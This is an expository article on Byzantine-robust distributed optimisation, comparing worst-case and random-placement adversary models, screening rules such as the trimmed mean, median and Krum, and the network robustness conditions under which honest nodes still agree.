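# Worst-Case and Average-Case Byzantine Models in Distributed Optimisation

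## Optimisation by a network of nodes, some of them Byzantine

In distributed optimisation, many machines fit one model together, and each holds part of the data. The machines, or nodes, may be phones, sensors, hospital computers, self-driving cars or the robots of a swarm. The data usually stay where they are because they are private or too large to move, so the nodes exchange the model's current parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. In a large network some nodes will malfunction, and an attacker may take over others. A *Byzantine* node may send any values, including different values to different recipients, and may coordinate with other Byzantine nodes. An *honest* node follows the algorithm.

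Designs that protect the honest nodes have either a worst-case or an average-case guarantee. A worst-case guarantee holds wherever the Byzantine nodes are. An average-case guarantee holds with high probability when the Byzantine nodes' positions, or the nodes that exchange values, are chosen at random. This guarantee is weaker but allows networks with far fewer connections.

### The shared objective and the gradient step

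Number the nodes from 1 to *n*. Node *i* has a local loss $f_i(x)$, which measures how badly the parameters $x$ fit the data at that node; in machine learning it is the average error over the node's own training examples. If every node is honest, the network looks for the $x$ that minimises the average of all *n* local losses. Byzantine nodes make that target useless, since nobody can check what their losses are. Su and Vaidya (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Optimization*, give the example of a node that behaves as though its loss were ½(x − 100)². The other nodes cannot distinguish a false loss from an honest one that happens to look like this. So the usual target leaves the Byzantine nodes out:

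$$\min_x \; \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} f_i(x),$$

where $H$ is the set of honest nodes. Fang, Yang and Bajwa (2019), in *BRIDGE*, call this the best one could hope for, with the awkward proviso that the algorithm does not know which nodes belong to $H$.

The standard method, decentralised gradient descent, repeats one step. In round *t* each node sends its parameters to its neighbours, takes a weighted average of what it receives and its own value, and then moves a little way down the slope of its own loss:

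$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_{j \in N_i \cup \{i\}} a_{ij}\, x_j(t) \;-\; \alpha_t \nabla f_i(x_i(t)).$$

Here $N_i$ is the neighbourhood of node *i*, the set of nodes that send it values. The weights $a_{ij}$ are non-negative and sum to one, $\nabla f_i$ is the gradient of the local loss, and $\alpha_t$ is the step size. In the variant of El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, each node takes its gradient step before combining values. Averaging brings the nodes towards agreement, and the gradients move the value they agree on towards one with a lower loss. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, state the conditions under which all nodes converge to the same minimiser when all are honest. The losses are convex with bounded gradients, every node can reach every other through the links, and the weights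 that all nodes, itself included, place on any one node's value also sum to one. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the parameters can travel as far as necessary, while their squares must have a finite sum, so that the influence of each node's private data dies away. Step sizes of 1/*t* satisfy both requirements.

### One false value in a plain average

Suppose a node holds the value 1 and receives 2 and 3, so the plain average is 2. If the third value instead comes from a Byzantine node that sends 300, the average becomes 101. The attacker can also set the average to an exact value. To make it 50, the Byzantine node sends 147, since (1 + 2 + 147)/3 = 50. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019) gives the general formula. If the honest contributions to an average of *n* vectors sum to $g$, and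 the attacker wants the result to be $g'$, the false contribution is $ng' - g$.

A Byzantine node can mislead the network without sending a huge value, which would be easy to spot. Suppose it sends 10 in every round, whatever it receives, while two honest nodes start at 0 and replace their values each round with the average of all three. Without gradient steps, the honest nodes move to 3.3, then 5.6, then 7.0, and after ten rounds they are within 0.2 of 10. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that, even with gradient steps, all honest nodes converge to the Byzantine node's constant if the step sizes shrink to zero and a path leads from that node to every other. Yang and colleagues point out that, in the averaging part of the algorithm, two such nodes with different constants prevent the network from reaching agreement.

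A check for nodes that never update their values cannot detect a node that runs the algorithm correctly on a false loss. Suppose two honest nodes have losses ½(x − 1)² and ½(x − 2)², whose average has its minimum at 1.5. A Byzantine node that follows the algorithm with the loss ½(x − 147)² moves the minimum of the three-way average to 50. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that if an algorithm always finds the exact minimiser when all nodes are honest, a single Byzantine node can steer it to any value and remain undetected. The attacker picks a loss whose slope at the desired point cancels the slopes of all the honest losses, and no test can expose it because an honest node could have had that loss. Robust rules, such as the trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values before averaging, therefore have to give up some exactness to limit the effect of false values.

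### Why position matters only without a server

In many systems, a central server sends out the parameters, receives a gradient from each node, combines the gradients and updates the model. (Yang and colleagues reserve the word "distributed" for this arrangement and "decentralised" for networks without a server, but note that other authors use the words interchangeably or the other way round.) Whichever *b* of the *n* nodes are Byzantine, the server receives *b* false gradients. Conditions for robustness with a server therefore depend only on *n* and *b*; a typical one is that *n* be at least 2*b* + 1.

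In a peer-to-peer network each node combines only the values from its own neighbourhood, so the number of false values it receives depends on where the *b* Byzantine nodes are, as well as on *b*. Consider a ring of 100 nodes, two of them Byzantine, in which each node exchanges parameters with the two nearest nodes on either side. If the Byzantine nodes are adjacent, the honest node on either side of them receives two false values among four. If they are on opposite sides of the ring, no honest node receives more than one. A rule that tolerates one false value per node is therefore adequate in the second case but not in the first.

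Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, treat the server as a limiting case of a network. A server that averages all clients gives the same result as a network in which every node is linked to every other, where an unfiltered false update reaches every node in a single round regardless of its origin. On sparser networks the update spreads hop by hop, so the position of its source affects how far it gets before training ends. This is also why the number of Byzantine nodes a system can tolerate is simple to determine for servers and difficult for networks. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) describes the question as open for arbitrary networks before proposing an answer.

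### What an adversary model fixes

An adversary model must specify how Byzantine nodes behave, how many there are, and where they are in the network. Papers often specify all three in one sentence, which makes their guarantees hard to compare.

The Byzantine model places almost no limits on how faulty nodes behave. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on whether to attack a city while traitors among them send contradictory messages. In Su and Vaidya's version, the attacker knows the network, the program at each honest node and the whole history of the run, and a Byzantine node may send different values to different neighbours in the same round. In a fully connected network, no agreement algorithm can tolerate more than a third of the nodes being Byzantine, but if faulty nodes must broadcast one value to all, an algorithm exists that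 tolerates any share below a half. Sundaram and Gharesifard call the broadcasting kind *malicious* and keep "Byzantine" for nodes that can send inconsistent values. Crash faults, in which a node works correctly until it stops sending messages, are at the mild end of the range.

The whole network contains *b* Byzantine nodes. Designers seldom know this number exactly, so they work with an upper bound. An honest node, however, has to cope with the Byzantine nodes in its own neighbourhood. *F* denotes the largest number of Byzantine nodes assumed to send values to any one honest node in a round.

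LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, separate the type of misbehaviour from what they call the scope of the threat, which covers number and position together. Two of their scopes have become standard:

- In the *F-total* model, the whole network contains at most *F* Byzantine nodes.
- In the *F-local* model, the neighbourhood of every honest node contains at most *F* Byzantine nodes, and the network as a whole may contain many more.

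Every F-total set is also F-local, but an F-local set can contain far more than F nodes. If every fifth node of the 100-node ring is Byzantine, each honest node has exactly one Byzantine neighbour, so the 20 Byzantine nodes form a 1-local set. The 1-total model would allow only one Byzantine node. *Event-Triggered Resilient Consensus of Networked Euler-Lagrange Systems Under Byzantine Attacks* (2025), a study of networked mechanical systems, adopts the F-local model because it is more general. However, the F-local condition limits where the Byzantine nodes can be, and an attacker with 20 nodes to place has no reason to space them out this way.

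In Sundaram and Gharesifard's model, the attacker selects the Byzantine set after the nodes receive their losses and before the algorithm starts, with full knowledge of the losses and the links. The attacker can place all *b* Byzantine nodes next to one honest node, or make all of that node's neighbours Byzantine if it has fewer than *b*. A design that must survive this has to set *F* = *b*, which requires large neighbourhoods. The trimmed-mean version of Fang and colleagues' method needs at least 2*b* + 1 neighbours at each node, which for 100 Byzantine nodes among 1,000 means 201 neighbours each.

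### The two guarantees

Let *B* be a set of *b* nodes, and say that a method *withstands* *B* if the honest nodes reach the promised accuracy when the members of *B* are Byzantine, whatever values they send. The worst-case guarantee reads:

> For every set *B* of *b* nodes, the method withstands *B*.

The guarantee for random placement reads:

> If chance draws *B* uniformly from all sets of *b* nodes, then with probability at least 1 − δ the method withstands *B*.

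The definition of withstanding includes the phrase "whatever values they send", so it applies in both models. Under random placement, the attacker cannot choose the positions of the Byzantine nodes, but can still see them and design the most damaging messages for those positions.

The difference between the worst-case and random-placement guarantees can be counted on the ring. Assume, for this count, that a method withstands two Byzantine nodes exactly when no honest node has both as neighbours. (A real method would also need enough links between groups of nodes, a property known as r-robustness, and this ring has too few links to meet the usual requirement.) Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 400 are at most four places apart, and for each of these some honest node has both members as neighbours. The worst-case guarantee is therefore false, but the random-placement guarantee is true with δ = 0.081,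 because the other 4,550 pairs, about 92 per cent, do no harm. That percentage is a fair description of the risk from faults that strike without regard to position. It is irrelevant for an attacker who can choose which nodes to corrupt, because the attacker needs only one bad pair, and any two adjacent nodes will do.

### Three relaxations under one name

"Average-case" is a loose label, and people apply it to three changes in the model that have little to do with one another.

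*Parameterizable Byzantine Broadcast in Loosely Connected Networks* (Maurer and Tixeuil, 2013) makes this change, *random position*, for a simpler task, spreading one message to all nodes. Maurer and Tixeuil consider it realistic when each node has a given probability of failing or being taken over by an attacker, or when the network assigns random positions to nodes that join, as some peer-to-peer systems do. Their motive is that allowing Byzantine nodes to be anywhere is much more restrictive. To reach agreement despite *b* Byzantine nodes in any positions, a network has to stay connected after losing any 2*b* nodes, so a grid in which each node has four neighbours tolerates only one Byzantine node, however large the grid. With random positions, earlier protocols had tolerated far more. Maurer and Tixeuil also accept that a small minority of honest nodes may end up with the false message,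 a separate concession that a reader should look for.

In *random contact*, the attacker still chooses the Byzantine set, but the neighbourhoods are random. LeBlanc and colleagues knew of existing random-contact algorithms for averaging, but of no work on how they perform under malicious attack. In the method of El Mrini and colleagues, each honest node requests parameters from *s* peers, drawn afresh from the whole network in every round. The number of Byzantine peers in one draw follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes the number of marked balls among *s* balls taken without replacement from an urn of *n* − 1 balls, *b* of them marked. With 10 Byzantine nodes among 100 and 15 peers per draw, the mean is about 1.5. *F* has to be larger than the mean, since it must cover the largest number of Byzantine peers that any honest node draws in any round, but it can be well below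 *b*. The guarantee is now that, for every set of *b* nodes, with probability at least *p* over the draws, no honest node ever draws more than *F* Byzantine peers. A node's position no longer matters, since every node is equally likely to draw every other. The attacker may know all the draws but cannot change them. Honest nodes must request values and not simply accept whatever arrives; otherwise every Byzantine node could send to every honest node in every round, and *F* would be *b* again.

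*Limited behaviour* restricts what Byzantine nodes send, but not their number or position. Su and Vaidya remark that the problem becomes easier as one assumes more structure in adversarial behaviour, and the broadcast restriction is an example. A stronger restriction limits the nodes to a list of particular attacks. This need not involve probability, and a method that withstands the listed attacks may fail against an unlisted one.

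A single design can use different assumptions for different parts of its argument. *FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) arranges nodes in a one-way ring and places at most *b* Byzantine nodes on it uniformly at random. The Byzantine nodes can send only a random vector or the average of the honest models with one parameter shifted by a large amount. Each node stores the latest models from the 2*b* nodes before it, which means 66 models per node in the paper's network of 100 nodes with 33 Byzantine. At least *b* of the stored models are honest wherever the Byzantine nodes are placed and whatever they send, so this guarantee is worst-case with *F* = *b*. The filters that then choose among the stored models are designed for the two assumed attacks, one filter for each. One looks for a single parameter that sticks out, and the other looks for a high loss on the node's own data.

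## Aggregation rules and the number of neighbours they need

To limit the effect of false values, a robust method replaces the plain average in decentralised gradient descent with another aggregation rule. The rules differ in how many neighbours each node must have. The BRIDGE framework of Fang and colleagues is a convenient place to compare them, because it keeps the rest of the algorithm fixed while the rule changes. In each round every node broadcasts its parameters to its neighbours, screens the values it receives, and takes a gradient step from the result:

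$$z_i(t) = \mathrm{screen}\big(\{x_j(t) : j \in N_i \cup \{i\}\}\big), \qquad x_i(t+1) = z_i(t) - \alpha_t \nabla f_i(x_i(t)).$$

The method reduces to decentralised gradient descent when its screening step is a plain weighted average. Nodes screen their neighbours afresh in every round and never permanently mark one as Byzantine, so a node that recovers from a temporary fault can contribute again. Each node computes only one gradient per round. ByRDiE, an earlier method, updates one parameter at a time, and in Fang and colleagues' tests it took thousands of times as long as this method to reach its final model.

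BRIDGE has four screening rules. Networks without a server already used the trimmed mean, and Yang and colleagues added the median, Krum and Bulyan from server-based learning. This changes the task slightly, because a server screens gradients that the nodes all computed at the same parameters, whereas a BRIDGE node screens the parameters themselves, which differ even among honest nodes until the network agrees.

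### The trimmed mean

Let *m* be the number of neighbours a node has and *d* the number of parameters in the model. In the trimmed mean, the node treats each parameter (each *coordinate* of the vector) separately. It sorts the *m* values it received for that coordinate, discards the *F* largest and the *F* smallest, and averages the rest with its own value, which it never discards:

$$[z_i]_k = \frac{1}{m - 2F + 1}\Big([x_i]_k + \sum_{j \in C_k} [x_j]_k\Big),$$

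where $C_k$ is the set of neighbours whose values for coordinate *k* survive.

Take a model with a single parameter and a node that holds the value 2.0, has seven neighbours and uses *F* = 2. It receives 2.2, 300, 1.0, 2.6, 2.5, 1.4 and 1.9, and the senders of 300 and 2.5 are Byzantine. In order, the values are

1.0, 1.4, 1.9, 2.2, 2.5, 2.6, 300.

The node discards the two lowest values, 1.0 and 1.4, and the two highest, 2.6 and 300. The screened value is (2.0 + 1.9 + 2.2 + 2.5)/4 = 2.15, whereas the plain average of all eight numbers would be 39.2. If the node's loss is ½(x − 1)², its slope at 2.0 is 1, and a step size of 0.1 takes the node from 2.15 to 2.05.

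The rule discarded three honest values and kept a false one. This does little harm, because 2.5 lies between values that honest neighbours sent, as must any false value that survives. The node has discarded *F* values at least as large as the survivor. At most *F* of its neighbours are Byzantine, and one of them sent the survivor, so at most *F* − 1 of the discarded values are false. At least one is therefore honest, and it is at least as large as the survivor. By the same argument, some honest value is no larger than the survivor. A Byzantine node that wants its value included in the average therefore has to send one within the range of the honest values. In the example, the attackers can raise the result to at most 2.175, by both sending enormous values, and lower it to at least 1.575, by both sending enormous negative ones.

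Fang and colleagues build their convergence proof on this fact. A number between two honest values is a weighted average of them (2.5 is 0.0625 × 1.0 + 0.9375 × 2.6), so they can rewrite every update as a weighted average of honest values alone, with weights that change from round to round. If the graph as a whole keeps enough links after the trimming, the honest nodes converge to agreement. With step sizes that shrink as 1/*t*, the gap between these nodes shrinks as √*d*/*t*.

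The argument also explains why a node needs at least 2*F* + 1 neighbours. All *F* false values may lie at either end of the list, so the node has to cut *F* values from both ends. That removes 2*F* values, whether or not they are false, and at least one must remain for the node to use any information from its neighbours. With exactly 2*F* neighbours, the formula returns the node's own value, and the node trains alone.

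### The median, Krum and Bulyan

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the node's own value and the values it receives, again separately for each coordinate. In the example, the two middle values of the eight numbers are 2.0 and 2.2, so the result is 2.1. The rule does not use *F* and needs only one neighbour.

That minimum only ensures that the node can compute a median. A node with the value 2.0 and one Byzantine neighbour that sends 300 gets a median of 151. For the median to lie between honest values, fewer than half of the *m* + 1 numbers can be false, so the node needs at least 2*F* neighbours, one fewer than the trimmed mean needs. Nobody has to know *F* in advance to compute the median.

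Krum compares whole vectors. For each neighbour *j*, the node adds up the distances from $x_j$ to the *m* − *F* − 2 vectors nearest to it, and it adopts the vector with the smallest total:

$$z_i = x_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\min_{j \in N_i} \sum_{h \sim j} \lVert x_h - x_j \rVert,$$

where *h* ∼ *j* means that $x_h$ is among those nearest vectors. The idea is that honest vectors lie close together, so a vector with many near neighbours is probably safe. In the example each total covers three distances, and 2.2 wins with 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8. The false value 2.5 scores 0.9, and 300 scores almost 900.

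The sum needs at least one term, so BRIDGE requires *F* + 3 neighbours for Krum. This again ensures only that the rule can run, and it falls well short of what resisting attack requires. With *F* + 3 neighbours, each vector's score is its distance to the nearest other vector. If two Byzantine nodes send the same vector, both copies score zero, however far they are from the honest vectors, and Krum selects one of them unless two honest vectors coincide. With *F* = 5 and 8 neighbours, any two of the five attackers can do this.

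The original analysis of Krum, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), makes a stronger assumption. A server receives *m* gradients, and at least *m* − 2*F* − 2 of the *m* − *F* − 2 vectors nearest to any candidate are honest. That lower bound is positive only if *m* is at least 2*F* + 3, or 13 when *F* = 5. Every score then includes the distance to some honest vector, and a false vector can win only if it lies close to honest ones.

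The fourth rule, in the style of Bulyan, runs Krum and the trimmed mean in sequence. The node uses Krum to choose one vector at a time from those remaining until it has *m* − 2*F*, and then takes the trimmed mean of the chosen vectors. Krum removes vectors that are far from the others overall, and trimming removes an extreme coordinate from a vector that is otherwise close. Each stage discards 2*F* vectors, so the node needs at least 4*F* + 1 neighbours. The full condition is max(4*F*, 3*F* + 2) + 1, but the second term changes the minimum only for *F* = 1, from 5 to 6. The node with seven neighbours could not use this rule with *F* = 2, because Krum would leave three vectors and the trimmed mean would have to discard four.

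Fang and colleagues give these minimum neighbourhoods and average computing costs for each node and round:

| Rule | What it screens | Minimum neighbourhood | At *F* = 5 | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | single coordinates | 2*F* + 1 | 11 | O(*md*) |
| Median | single coordinates | 1 | 1 | O(*md*) |
| Krum | whole vectors | *F* + 3 | 8 | O(*m*²*d*) |
| Krum, then trimmed mean | vectors, then coordinates | max(4*F*, 3*F* + 2) + 1 | 21 | O(*m*²*d*) |

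The square in the last two rows comes from computing the distances between all pairs of vectors. Doubling the neighbourhood doubles the computation for the trimmed mean and the median, but quadruples it for the Krum-based rules.

The column for *F* = 5 makes the median and Krum appear to need far fewer neighbours than they do. For the arguments above to show that a node is protected, it needs 11 neighbours with the trimmed mean, 10 with the median and 13 with Krum, so the three rules differ little. These figures cover only a single step at a single node. Fang and colleagues prove convergence only for the trimmed mean, and say that every other variant needs its own analysis.

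Fang and colleagues compare all four rules by training a linear classifier on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, across fifty nodes, with a link between each pair of nodes with probability 0.5. With no Byzantine nodes and *F* set to 1, plain averaging reaches an accuracy of 87.8 per cent, the trimmed mean 87.6, the median 87.3, Krum 86.9 and the Bulyan-style rule 83.1. Fang and colleagues attribute the trimmed mean's lead among the four rules to the number of neighbours whose information it retains. Krum keeps only one vector. On a harder task, training a neural network on CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs) with two or four Byzantine nodes, Krum gets stuck at a poor solution, while the trimmed mean and the median come close to the accuracy of training in one place.

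With 24 Byzantine nodes among the 50, the trimmed mean would need 49 neighbours at every node and Krum would need 27. Nodes have only 24.5 neighbours on average, so only the median can run. It performs well, but this result is weaker than it sounds. Nearly two in five honest nodes in such a network should be taking the median of at least as many false values as honest ones, so the rule has no guarantee at those nodes. The Byzantine nodes in these tests also broadcast random vectors, whose values may fall on both sides of the honest ones and partly cancel, so attackers who all pushed in the same direction would be a harder test.

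### Choosing *F*

For every rule except the median, the designer has to supply *F* before the algorithm starts. An upper bound is enough. In the first version of BRIDGE, Yang and Bajwa (2019) add that the method remains competitive if no node is faulty. They set *F* = *b*, as worst-case placement requires.

If *F* is too low, the protection fails abruptly. Suppose that the sender of 2.6 in the example is also Byzantine, and that all three attackers send 300 while the node still uses *F* = 2. The node discards 1.0, 1.4 and two copies of 300, then averages 1.9, 2.2 and the remaining 300 with its own 2.0 to get 76.5. The attackers could have made this result as large as they liked by sending a larger number, because no honest value now bounds the remaining one from above. The damage can also spread, because the honest node broadcasts its new value. A neighbour that uses *F* = 2 and already has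 two Byzantine neighbours then receives three bad values and has the same problem.

If the bound *F* is set too high, every node needs two more neighbours for each extra unit of *F*, and it discards more of the information it receives. With *F* = 3, the node in the example keeps only the middle one of its seven received values, so the trimmed mean becomes the median of the neighbours' values, averaged with the node's own value. The loss of accuracy depends on how different the honest nodes' data are.

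One value of *F* rarely suits all nodes. According to *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), the number of Byzantine neighbours varies greatly between honest nodes, and the paper's decentralised form of Bulyan has a separate bound for each node. In the random networks of Fang and colleagues, 4 of 50 nodes are Byzantine and each pair is linked with probability 0.5, so an honest node has two Byzantine neighbours on average. But about three of the 46 honest nodes will have all four Byzantine nodes as neighbours, and about three will have none. A common *F* of 2 would be too low for about 14 nodes, while a common *F* of 4 would be safe everywhere but make most nodes discard more honest values than they need to. A node could set its own bound only if it knew something about its neighbours, but nodes are usually assumed not to know this.

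The median does not require choosing a bound on the number of false values, but it stops protecting a node once half the values are false. Clipping rules, which limit how far any received value can pull a node, need either such a bound or a threshold in its place.

### Models with many parameters

When the nodes are estimating a single number, as in the worked example, keeping the surviving values between honest values is very useful. The minimiser of a sum of convex losses always lies between the smallest and largest of the nodes' own minimisers, so a method that keeps the nodes inside that interval keeps them near the right answer.

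This fails with two or more parameters. Suppose one node has the loss ½(x² + y²), minimised at (0, 0), and another has the loss (x − 1)² + (x − 1)y + ½y², minimised at (1, 0). Their sum is minimised at (0.6, 0.2), which is off the line between those two points. So a filter that confines the nodes to the region between the local minimisers can exclude the true solution.

Another weakness of coordinate-wise rules is that they can produce a vector that no node holds. If a node and its two neighbours have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). Each coordinate lies within the range of the honest values, but the median is not a weighted average of the three vectors, because the coordinates of every such average sum to one.

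Kuwaranancharoen, Xin and Sundaram, in *Scalable Distributed Optimization of Multi-Dimensional Functions Despite Byzantine Adversaries*, which expands their conference paper of 2020, designed two filters for this case. Each node keeps, besides its parameters, a reference point that gives it a general sense of direction. Both start at the minimiser of the node's own loss. In every round the nodes exchange both vectors, and each node updates its reference point with a form of coordinate-wise trimming. It screens the parameters as follows:

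1. The distance filter discards up to *F* neighbours' vectors, those furthest from the node's reference point, but only if they are further away than the node's own vector.
2. The min-max filter goes through the coordinates one by one. If a neighbour's value is among the *F* largest and above the node's own, or among the *F* smallest and below it, the node discards that neighbour's entire vector.

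The node then averages the remaining vectors and takes a gradient step from the average. In the paper's example, eight nodes with two parameters each are all linked to one another, two are Byzantine, and *F* = 2. Node 1 holds (4, 2) and has its reference point at (0, 0). Only one of the seven vectors it receives is further from the reference point than its own, so the distance filter discards only that vector, which came from a Byzantine node. The min-max filter then removes four honest vectors. Node 1 keeps (4, 1) from an honest neighbour and (3, 2) from a Byzantine one, averages them with its own vector to get (3.75, 1.75), and steps to (2.8, 1.6).

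The filters discarded four honest vectors out of five in the two-dimensional case, and they can discard more as the dimension *d* grows. The distance filter discards up to *F* vectors, and the min-max filter discards up to 2*F* more for each coordinate, for a total of up to (2*d* + 1)*F*. To guarantee that the honest nodes converge to agreement, the network must therefore be ((2*d* + 1)*F* + 1)-robust. In an *r*-robust network, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with *r* or more neighbours outside that group. When *r* is 2 or more, this means every node has at least *r* neighbours. At *F* = 5, each node needs at least 26 neighbours for a model with two parameters and 10,006 for a model with a thousand, which rules the method out for most of machine learning.

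Without the min-max filter, the requirement falls to (2*F* + 1)-robustness, whatever the number of parameters. The distance filter still keeps the nodes bounded, because any false vector that passes it is no further from the reference point than some honest vector. If the false vector is no further away than the node's own, then the node's own vector is an example. Otherwise, the node has discarded *F* other vectors at least as far away as the false one, and at least one of them is honest, by the same count as for the trimmed mean. All honest nodes end up in a ball that is centred on a common point and contains the true minimiser. But they may not agree with one another, since a false vector can be close enough to the reference point to pass the filter and still have a coordinate outside the range of the honest values.

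In a fully connected network of 100 nodes with two parameters, the two filters together tolerate 9 Byzantine neighbours per node, and the distance filter alone tolerates 24. With 25 parameters, the two filters together tolerate none, while the distance filter alone still tolerates 24.

The trimmed mean in BRIDGE also needs only 2*F* + 1 neighbours for a model of any size, because it discards single coordinates rather than whole vectors, and it does guarantee agreement. However, the proof that BRIDGE finds the right model assumes that the examples at all nodes come from the same distribution. The error grows with √(*d*/*N*) for a model with *d* parameters and *N* examples per node, so a larger model needs more data, whereas with the min-max filter it would need more neighbours. Kuwaranancharoen and colleagues assume only convex losses with bounded slopes and allow the nodes' losses to differ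 freely. They also cite earlier work in which sophisticated attacks succeeded against BRIDGE when each node had a finite amount of data.

The dependence on *d* is not unique to their filter. Kuwaranancharoen and colleagues cite results on plain agreement, without optimisation, in which nodes need a number of neighbours proportional to *dF* to stay inside the region that the honest vectors span. For four or more parameters, the computing time of those methods also grows exponentially with *d*.

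In their own simulation, 25 nodes with two parameters each form an 11-robust network, which tolerates *F* = 2 with both filters and *F* = 5 with the distance filter alone. The Byzantine nodes are stronger than those in the BRIDGE tests because they know which values each neighbour's filter will accept and send the most misleading of these. After 300 rounds with both filters, the average of the honest nodes is 0.206 from the true minimiser. With the distance filter alone, the results are somewhat worse under the same settings, but the honest nodes still seem to converge to one another, though no theorem guarantees this.

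## Network connectivity under worst-case placement

A network may never reach agreement even if every node has at least 2*F* + 1 neighbours, enough to trim the values it receives safely. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) gives an example in which *n* nodes are split into two equal groups, and each node is linked to every other node in its own group and to exactly one node in the other. With *n* = 100, every node has 50 neighbours. If all nodes in one group hold 0 and all nodes in the other hold 1, a node at 0 receives 49 zeros and a single 1. Using the trimmed mean with *F* = 1, it discards the 1 as the largest value and one zero as the smallest, and stays at 0. The nodes at 1 stay at 1 for the same reason, so trimming alone keeps the groups from agreeing, even though no node is Byzantine.

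Gradient steps need not bring the two groups together. If every node at 0 has the loss ½x² and every node at 1 has the loss ½(x − 1)², all the gradients are zero. The groups stay at 0 and 1 for ever, although the average loss has its minimum at 0.5.

This network is very well connected by the usual measure, *connectivity*, which is the smallest number of nodes whose removal splits the network. Here it is *n*/2, or 50, because separating the groups requires removing one node from each of the 50 pairs. The network is still weak because the 50 links between the groups are spread so that no node has more than one, and each node trims on its own.

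### r-robustness

A network is *r-robust* if, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with *r* or more neighbours outside its group. The two groups need not cover the whole network. Every *r*-robust network is also *r*-connected, but *r*-connectivity only requires the nodes in at least one group to have *r* outside neighbours between them, whereas *r*-robustness requires a single node to have all *r*. The two-group network is only 1-robust, because no node in either half has two neighbours in the other half.

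A network of five nodes, A to E, with nine links joining every pair except C and E, is 3-robust. Of any two disjoint groups of nodes, at least one has no more than two members, so it is enough to show that every group of one or two nodes has a member with at least three neighbours outside the group. Single nodes meet this condition because every node has at least three neighbours. A, B and D have four each, so in any pair that includes one of them, that node has at least three neighbours outside the pair. The only other pair is C and E, which are not linked to each other, so all three neighbours of each are outside the pair.

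Removing the link between A and B leaves every node with at least three neighbours, which the trimmed mean needs for *F* = 1, and the network is still 3-connected. But it is no longer 3-robust, because in the groups {A, C} and {B, E} every node has only two neighbours outside its group. Suppose A and C hold 0, B and E hold 1, and a Byzantine node at D sends 0 to A and C and 1 to B and E. Then A receives 0 from C, 0 from D and 1 from E, discards the 1 and one of the zeros, and stays at 0. C also stays at 0, and B and E stay at 1, in every round. With the missing link restored, A also receives a 1 from B, keeps a 0 and a 1 after trimming, and moves to 1/3. In the eight-link network, the honest nodes still agree if the Byzantine node is at any position other than D, but the worst-case guarantee fails because it must hold for all five positions.

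LeBlanc and colleagues proved the general result for W-MSR, a close relative of the trimmed mean. Under the F-local model, the honest nodes converge to a common value if the network is (2*F* + 1)-robust, whatever the Byzantine nodes send. The proof compares the honest nodes that have the highest values with those that have the lowest. Because these groups are disjoint, robustness guarantees that one of them, say the high one, contains a node with at least 2*F* + 1 neighbours outside the group. At most *F* of these neighbours are Byzantine, so at least *F* + 1 are honest and have lower values. Trimming removes at most *F* values from the lower end, so at least one lower value remains and lowers the node's value. The gap between the highest and lowest honest values therefore shrinks to zero.

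Sundaram and Gharesifard extend the result to optimisation, where each node also takes gradient steps. They give a necessary and sufficient condition for networks that contain at most *F* Byzantine nodes in total, each of which must broadcast the same value to all its neighbours. The condition refines r-robustness by counting how many nodes have *r* outside neighbours. The network need not always meet the requirement. According to Sood, Elumar and Yağan (2025), in *On Balancing Sparsity with Reliable Connectivity in Distributed Network Design*, earlier work guarantees agreement if the links active over any period of bounded length together form a (2*F* + 1)-robust network.

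Even a network with every possible link is only ⌈*n*/2⌉-robust, so the theorem can cover *F* Byzantine nodes only if *n* is at least 4*F* + 1. Under worst-case placement *F* equals *b*, so the theorem applies only when fewer than a quarter of all nodes are Byzantine, however many links the designer adds.

### The limit that connectivity sets for every algorithm

Ordinary connectivity still matters. As noted earlier, *F* coordinated nodes can block agreement on some functions of the initial values, whatever the algorithm, unless the network stays connected after losing any 2*F* nodes. If removing some set of 2*F* nodes would split the network in two, everything one side learns about the other has to pass through those nodes. If *F* of them relay one version and the other *F* relay a different one, the receiving side cannot tell which version is false. With 2*F* + 1 relays, the honest ones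 are in the majority.

*On Connectivity and Robustness in Random Intersection Graphs* (Zhao, Yağan and Gligor, 2019) cites the result that a network of more than 3*F* nodes, at most *F* of them Byzantine, can reach agreement exactly when it is (2*F* + 1)-connected. Algorithms that achieve this usually assume that every node knows the layout of the whole network, which is unrealistic for a large one. A node that trims needs only its neighbours' values and the number *F*, but the network must meet a stricter condition. The two-group network of 100 nodes is 50-connected, so algorithms with full knowledge of the layout could withstand 24 Byzantine nodes, while the robustness theorem does not guarantee that trimming withstands even one.

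### The reduced-graph condition

The convergence proof for the trimmed mean in BRIDGE relies on a condition with the same purpose, which describes the network that remains after trimming. Deleting the Byzantine nodes with all their links, and then *b* more incoming links at each honest node, leaves a *reduced graph*. A network has many reduced graphs because the *b* links can be chosen in different ways. Fang and colleagues assume that each one contains a *source component* of at least *b* + 1 nodes, meaning a set of nodes that can each pass values along the remaining links to every other node.

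The extra deleted links represent honest values that a node may trim. Which ones it trims depends on that round's values, which the attacker can influence, so the proof must cover every sequence of reduced graphs. Fang and colleagues multiply the weights that the honest values receive in successive rounds. If every reduced graph has a source component, the influence of any one starting value eventually becomes the same at all honest nodes, so the nodes agree. The two-group network fails this test with *b* = 1 because each node can lose its only link to the other group, and then no node reaches both groups.

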